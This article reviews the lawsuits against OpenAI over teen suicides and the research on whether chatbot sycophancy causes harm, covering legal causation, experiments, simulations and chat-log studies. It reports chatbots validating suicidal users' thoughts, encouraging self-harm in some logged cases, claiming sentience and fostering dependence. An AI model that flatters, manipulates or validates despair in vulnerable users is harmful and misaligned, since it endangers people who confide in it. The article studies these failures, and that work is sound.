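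Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, responded to the terms-of-use argument by saying that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act. Misuse is a weaker defence when a manufacturer could foresee it, and the amended complaint quotes Altman saying that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". OpenAI's objection that the family quoted the chats selectively is harder to judge while the transcripts remain sealed, and the same concern applies to the company's own count of referrals.

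### What the families have to prove

The Raines allege that GPT-4o's defects were a "substantial factor" in Adam's death. California's standard jury instruction defines this as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it needn't be the only cause. Conduct generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

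Adam's history therefore doesn't defeat the claim by itself. OpenAI would have to persuade a jury that he would have died anyway, or that ChatGPT's contribution was trivial. It could also argue that his suicide was an independent act that broke the chain of causation. Courts have often held this about suicide, with exceptions.

The test applies to the alleged defect rather than to ChatGPT as a whole. If a jury decided that the information about methods contributed to a death but that the validation made no difference, the family could win without showing that sycophancy caused any harm. The Raines also plead failure to warn as a separate substantial factor, arguing that a proper warning would have led Adam's parents to monitor or prevent his use. A verdict for them would settle the scientific question about sycophancy only if the jury made separate findings on the methods information, the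 validation and the lack of a warning.

### The state of the litigation

In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 cases, including the Raines' and the seven from November, as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. OpenAI supported coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused the cases until a coordination judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed the plaintiffs' leadership team in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

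A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service and so not subject to strict product liability, which can make a maker liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. If the courts agreed, the families would have to rely more heavily on negligence. The cases had not reached trial by early December 2026.

In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related federal wrongful-death suit over a murder-suicide because the parallel state case would not resolve all the federal suit's claims, as reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling did not address causation.

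After the private suits, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states share lawyers, that their complaints contain large identical passages, and that many of their claims resemble the claims about teenagers and social media that states had recently settled with Meta.

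The coordinated proceeding has also grown. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put it at 33 suits on 1 December, but the exact size is uncertain because this is a local news outlet's count, not the court's. One new plaintiff is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas unprompted, which differs from alleging that it agreed with ideas his son already held. OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, so evidence about that model's sycophancy cannot explain the replies Mathias received in his last weeks.

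## What research shows about whether agreement causes harm

To show that a chatbot's agreement harmed someone, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened if the chatbot had disagreed. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the usual solution is to assign people at random to an agreeable chatbot or a more candid one and compare the groups. Comparing ChatGPT users with non-users would mix the effect of agreement with the effects of information, constant availability and whatever led people to confide in a chatbot.

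An ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers assign suicidal people to a chatbot that affirms their despair. Researchers have therefore studied individual steps by which agreement might lead to harm, mostly with people who aren't suicidal or with simulated suicidal users.

### Experiments on people

The best causal evidence comes from three experiments with 2,405 US adults, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). In two of them, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

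After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined disputes.

Cheng and colleagues measured opinions and intentions, not suicidal thoughts or later behaviour. They also had no neutral comparison, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler rather than agreement making them surer. That uncertainty matters less for the lawsuits, because the families argue that ChatGPT should have disagreed.

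It is harder to know whether the result applies to despair, because the participants became more confident in a flattering belief about themselves, while a suicidal person may believe something damning. The finding about relationships is easier to apply, because being less willing to mend a quarrel and more inclined to return to the chatbot is a mild form of the withdrawal alleged in the Raine and Shamblin complaints.

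One of the experiments also varied the tone of the replies. Endorsement changed participants' judgements, but a warm, human-like style did not. This suggests that warmth alone is not the problem, although reading one reply is very different from months of attachment to a chatbot.

### How chatbots answer suicidal users

Agreement can explain the deaths only if chatbots agree with suicidal users, and several of the best-known tests measured something else. In 2025 McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, tested whether three chatbots would answer 30 questions about suicide, asking each chatbot every question 100 times. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, all three declined to answer the questions clinicians rated most dangerous. PsyPost reports that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones, while Gemini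 did so only 25% of the time.

*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five newer models and collected 30,000 replies. The models directly answered 4.6% of the most dangerous questions in the consumer apps and 24.8% through the programming interface. Both studies examined the information chatbots provide, not whether they agree with users.

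RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) reports another test, in which two of three models came close to mental health professionals, or surpassed them, at judging replies to suicidal people. The researchers did not test whether the models would give appropriate replies themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Moore and others that did examine chatbots' replies in therapy settings. Some replies encouraged delusional thinking, which fits the sycophancy account, but chatbots also expressed stigma towards people with mental illness, which is not flattery.

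Longer simulated conversations come closer to the situations in the lawsuits. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and mania. Each user wanted something specific, such as validation of a harmful belief or permission for a risky act. Across 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, concerning behaviour became more common as the conversations went on. It was worst when ordinary support reinforced the user's particular vulnerability, and much rarer with psychologically healthy simulated users. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors, except for xAI's Grok.

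These simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often failures happen in ordinary use. Clinicians also agreed only modestly about which replies were concerning, with a correlation of 0.41 between two clinicians' ratings of the same reply.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models and found newer ones far less likely to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Most were still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. The company Mpathic found a similar weakness in 300 role plays designed by clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or built up slowly.

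OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. That supports the claim that GPT-4o could have responded better, but OpenAI did not say how many of the undesired answers involved agreement.

In a more recent experiment, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The user opened each conversation by disclosing suicidal thoughts, then declined outside help whenever the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times. The chatbots recommended help in 99.7% of first replies but varied widely in how long they persisted. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after one refusal,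 while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through nearly all ten.

Chatbots that gave way sooner to users who refused help were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five product lines with two versions to compare, the newer one gave way sooner, and in OpenAI's two lines persistence fell by about half. Giving way like this resembles sycophancy, but it isn't the same as agreeing that the user should die. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply after a refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 2% of them. Nepal and colleagues say nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

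Counting referrals can also miss agreement in the same reply. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a simulated conversation with a suicidal teenage girl in which Grok 4.3 supplied crisis lines while validating her suicidal thoughts. This is one reply from one simulation, but OpenAI's count of referrals in Adam Raine's chats could miss the same kind of agreement.

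### Real conversations

Moore and colleagues analysed chat logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages, most of them exchanged with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. They put the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy at over 80% in their introduction and over 70% in their results. Both figures include messages that summarise what the user has said, which people also do to show they have listened.

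The researchers checked by hand every message labelled as suicidal and confirmed that 69 were. The chatbot acknowledged the person's pain in 66.2% of these cases, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

The percentages come from participants who had reported psychological harm from chatbots (their own or, in some cases, a relative's). Many came from a support group or had appeared in news stories, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. Because the study had no comparison group of similar people who came to no harm, the percentages can't show whether sycophancy was more common in the harmful conversations. If 70% of messages in harmless conversations were also sycophantic, the high rate would not explain the harm.

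Evidence from clinics and surveys has similar limits. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful. The psychiatrist Sakata reported 12 hospitalisations in one year associated with chatbot-related psychosis, according to *When the market asks no price*. In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents cited in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. The survey figures depend on what the adolescents remembered and what they counted as encouragement, and they don't show what happened afterwards.

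### How agreement could strengthen a belief

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to test whether agreement alone is enough to mislead a reasonable person. They simulated a user who starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she states one of the two, and the more she believes the false claim, the more often she states it. The chatbot then reports a piece of evidence. With probability π, it selects or invents evidence for whatever she just said. Otherwise, it truthfully reports a piece chosen at random.

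Genuine evidence points to the truth 60% of the time. A user who assumes the chatbot is impartial therefore updates like this after a reply that favours the false claim:

new odds of the false claim = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)

Each reply favouring the falsehood multiplies the user's odds of believing it by 1.5, and each reply favouring the truth divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, she becomes more than 99% sure of the falsehood once she has received 12 more replies for it than against it, because 1.5¹² is about 130. Sycophancy makes this more likely by creating a loop in which she voices the belief more often as it grows, and the chatbot then supplies more evidence for it.

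The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. An impartial chatbot almost never led the user to 99% confidence in the falsehood, while a fully sycophantic one did so half the time. Even at a sycophancy level of π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could still select which truths to report. Warning the user also helped, but a moderately sycophantic chatbot could still mislead her because its bias was harder to detect.

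Under the simulation's assumptions, agreement alone can produce false certainty. The simulation does not show how often this happens to people, who can also hear from friends, relatives and doctors. It models belief in a yes-or-no fact, but not mood or the step from belief to action. Chandra and colleagues describe a closer human parallel, "co-rumination", in which adolescent friends repeatedly validate each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed.

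### Why the large numbers do not measure an effect

In an October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on The Decoder's figure of roughly 800 million weekly users. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its system produces false positives. When a condition is rare, false positives can make up a large share of the cases found. For example, if 1,000 in every million users were planning suicide, and a detector caught 800 of them while wrongly flagging 0.07% of everyone else, it would flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15%. Nearly half of them would be false alarms.

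Even a perfect count would show only how many suicidal people use ChatGPT, and many of them would have had suicidal thoughts without it. According to a figure cited by Platformer, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), Altman said that about 15,000 people die by suicide each week and that, if 10% of them used ChatGPT, around 1,500 might have talked to it first. The 1,500 figure is an estimate, not a count from OpenAI's records. The World Health Organization's figure of about 720,000 suicides a year is equivalent to about 13,800 a week, slightly fewer than Altman said. His estimate also assumes that every user who died might have discussed suicide with ChatGPT.

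More importantly, the same 1,500 deaths are compatible with opposite effects:

| Assumed effect of ChatGPT on these users' risk | Weekly deaths without ChatGPT | Weekly deaths with ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 10% | 1,364 | 1,500 | 136 more |
| None | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Lowers it by 10% | 1,667 | 1,500 | 167 fewer |

Altman concluded instead that ChatGPT "probably didn't save their lives". But the deaths would not include anyone it did save, and would not show which people it had harmed.

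OpenAI is better placed than outsiders to make the missing comparison because it already runs A/B tests. Deaths would be too rare to compare in a short test. At the world's average suicide rate, a million users would have about three suicides in two weeks, so even a doubling could easily be due to chance. Signs of suicidal intent are far more common. By OpenAI's estimate, about 1,500 in a million users would show them each week, enough to detect a 10% difference between two groups of a million. Such a difference might not reflect harm, since people may tell an agreeable chatbot more without feeling any worse.

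### What researchers and clinicians conclude

Researchers who think agreement probably plays a causal role mostly reason from how it could cause harm. Weilnhammer and colleagues, who include clinical psychiatrists, argue that validation and empathy can amplify the processes that sustain a mental illness. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* similarly argues that flattering design and inadequate safeguards may have contributed to a teenager's suicide. The experiments in *Science* strengthen this case by showing that agreement changes people's judgements after a single conversation. But those experiments did not measure suicidality, and the simulations of vulnerable users involved no real people.

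Moore and colleagues are more cautious, even though their logs contain some of the most disturbing real replies. They describe their findings as correlations and call for long-term studies of whether particular messages lead to bad outcomes. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* identified at least three suicides or attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. It also urges caution because it relied on media accounts. One could object that a trial with deaths as the outcome would be unethical, so waiting for one means never reaching a conclusion. Full transcripts and medical histories could still make a causal account of an individual death more or less convincing.

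Others put more weight on prior illness. The best evidence for this is a large longitudinal study, cited in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, which found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI. Distress can therefore lead to heavy chatbot use, so a link between the two does not show that the chatbot use came first. But in simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues, chatbots gave their most concerning replies to vulnerable users, so prior illness and the chatbot's behaviour could both contribute.

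There is also evidence that chatbots can help. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites two meta-analyses of randomised trials suggesting that chatbots built for therapy may reduce depression and anxiety. Moore and colleagues describe a trial of one such chatbot, Therabot, in which users' symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. None of these trials tested a general-purpose chatbot like GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues also note that talking about suicidal thoughts and having someone acknowledge them can help, so a chatbot that contradicted every disclosure might do harm too.

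Sycophancy may also be the wrong feature to single out. In the chat logs, conversations went on more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, and also lasted longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. How far these behaviours offer an alternative explanation to sycophancy depends partly on how sycophancy is defined. Moore and colleagues count a chatbot's claim to understand the user better than anyone else as sycophancy, while others might call it manipulation or encouragement of dependence. *Characterizing the spiral* observes that writers on AI-associated delusions apply "sycophancy" to validating beliefs, elaborating on them, being effusive and mirroring emotions. These could affect a suicidal person differently, so an experiment that treated them as one behaviour could fail to identify which is harmful.
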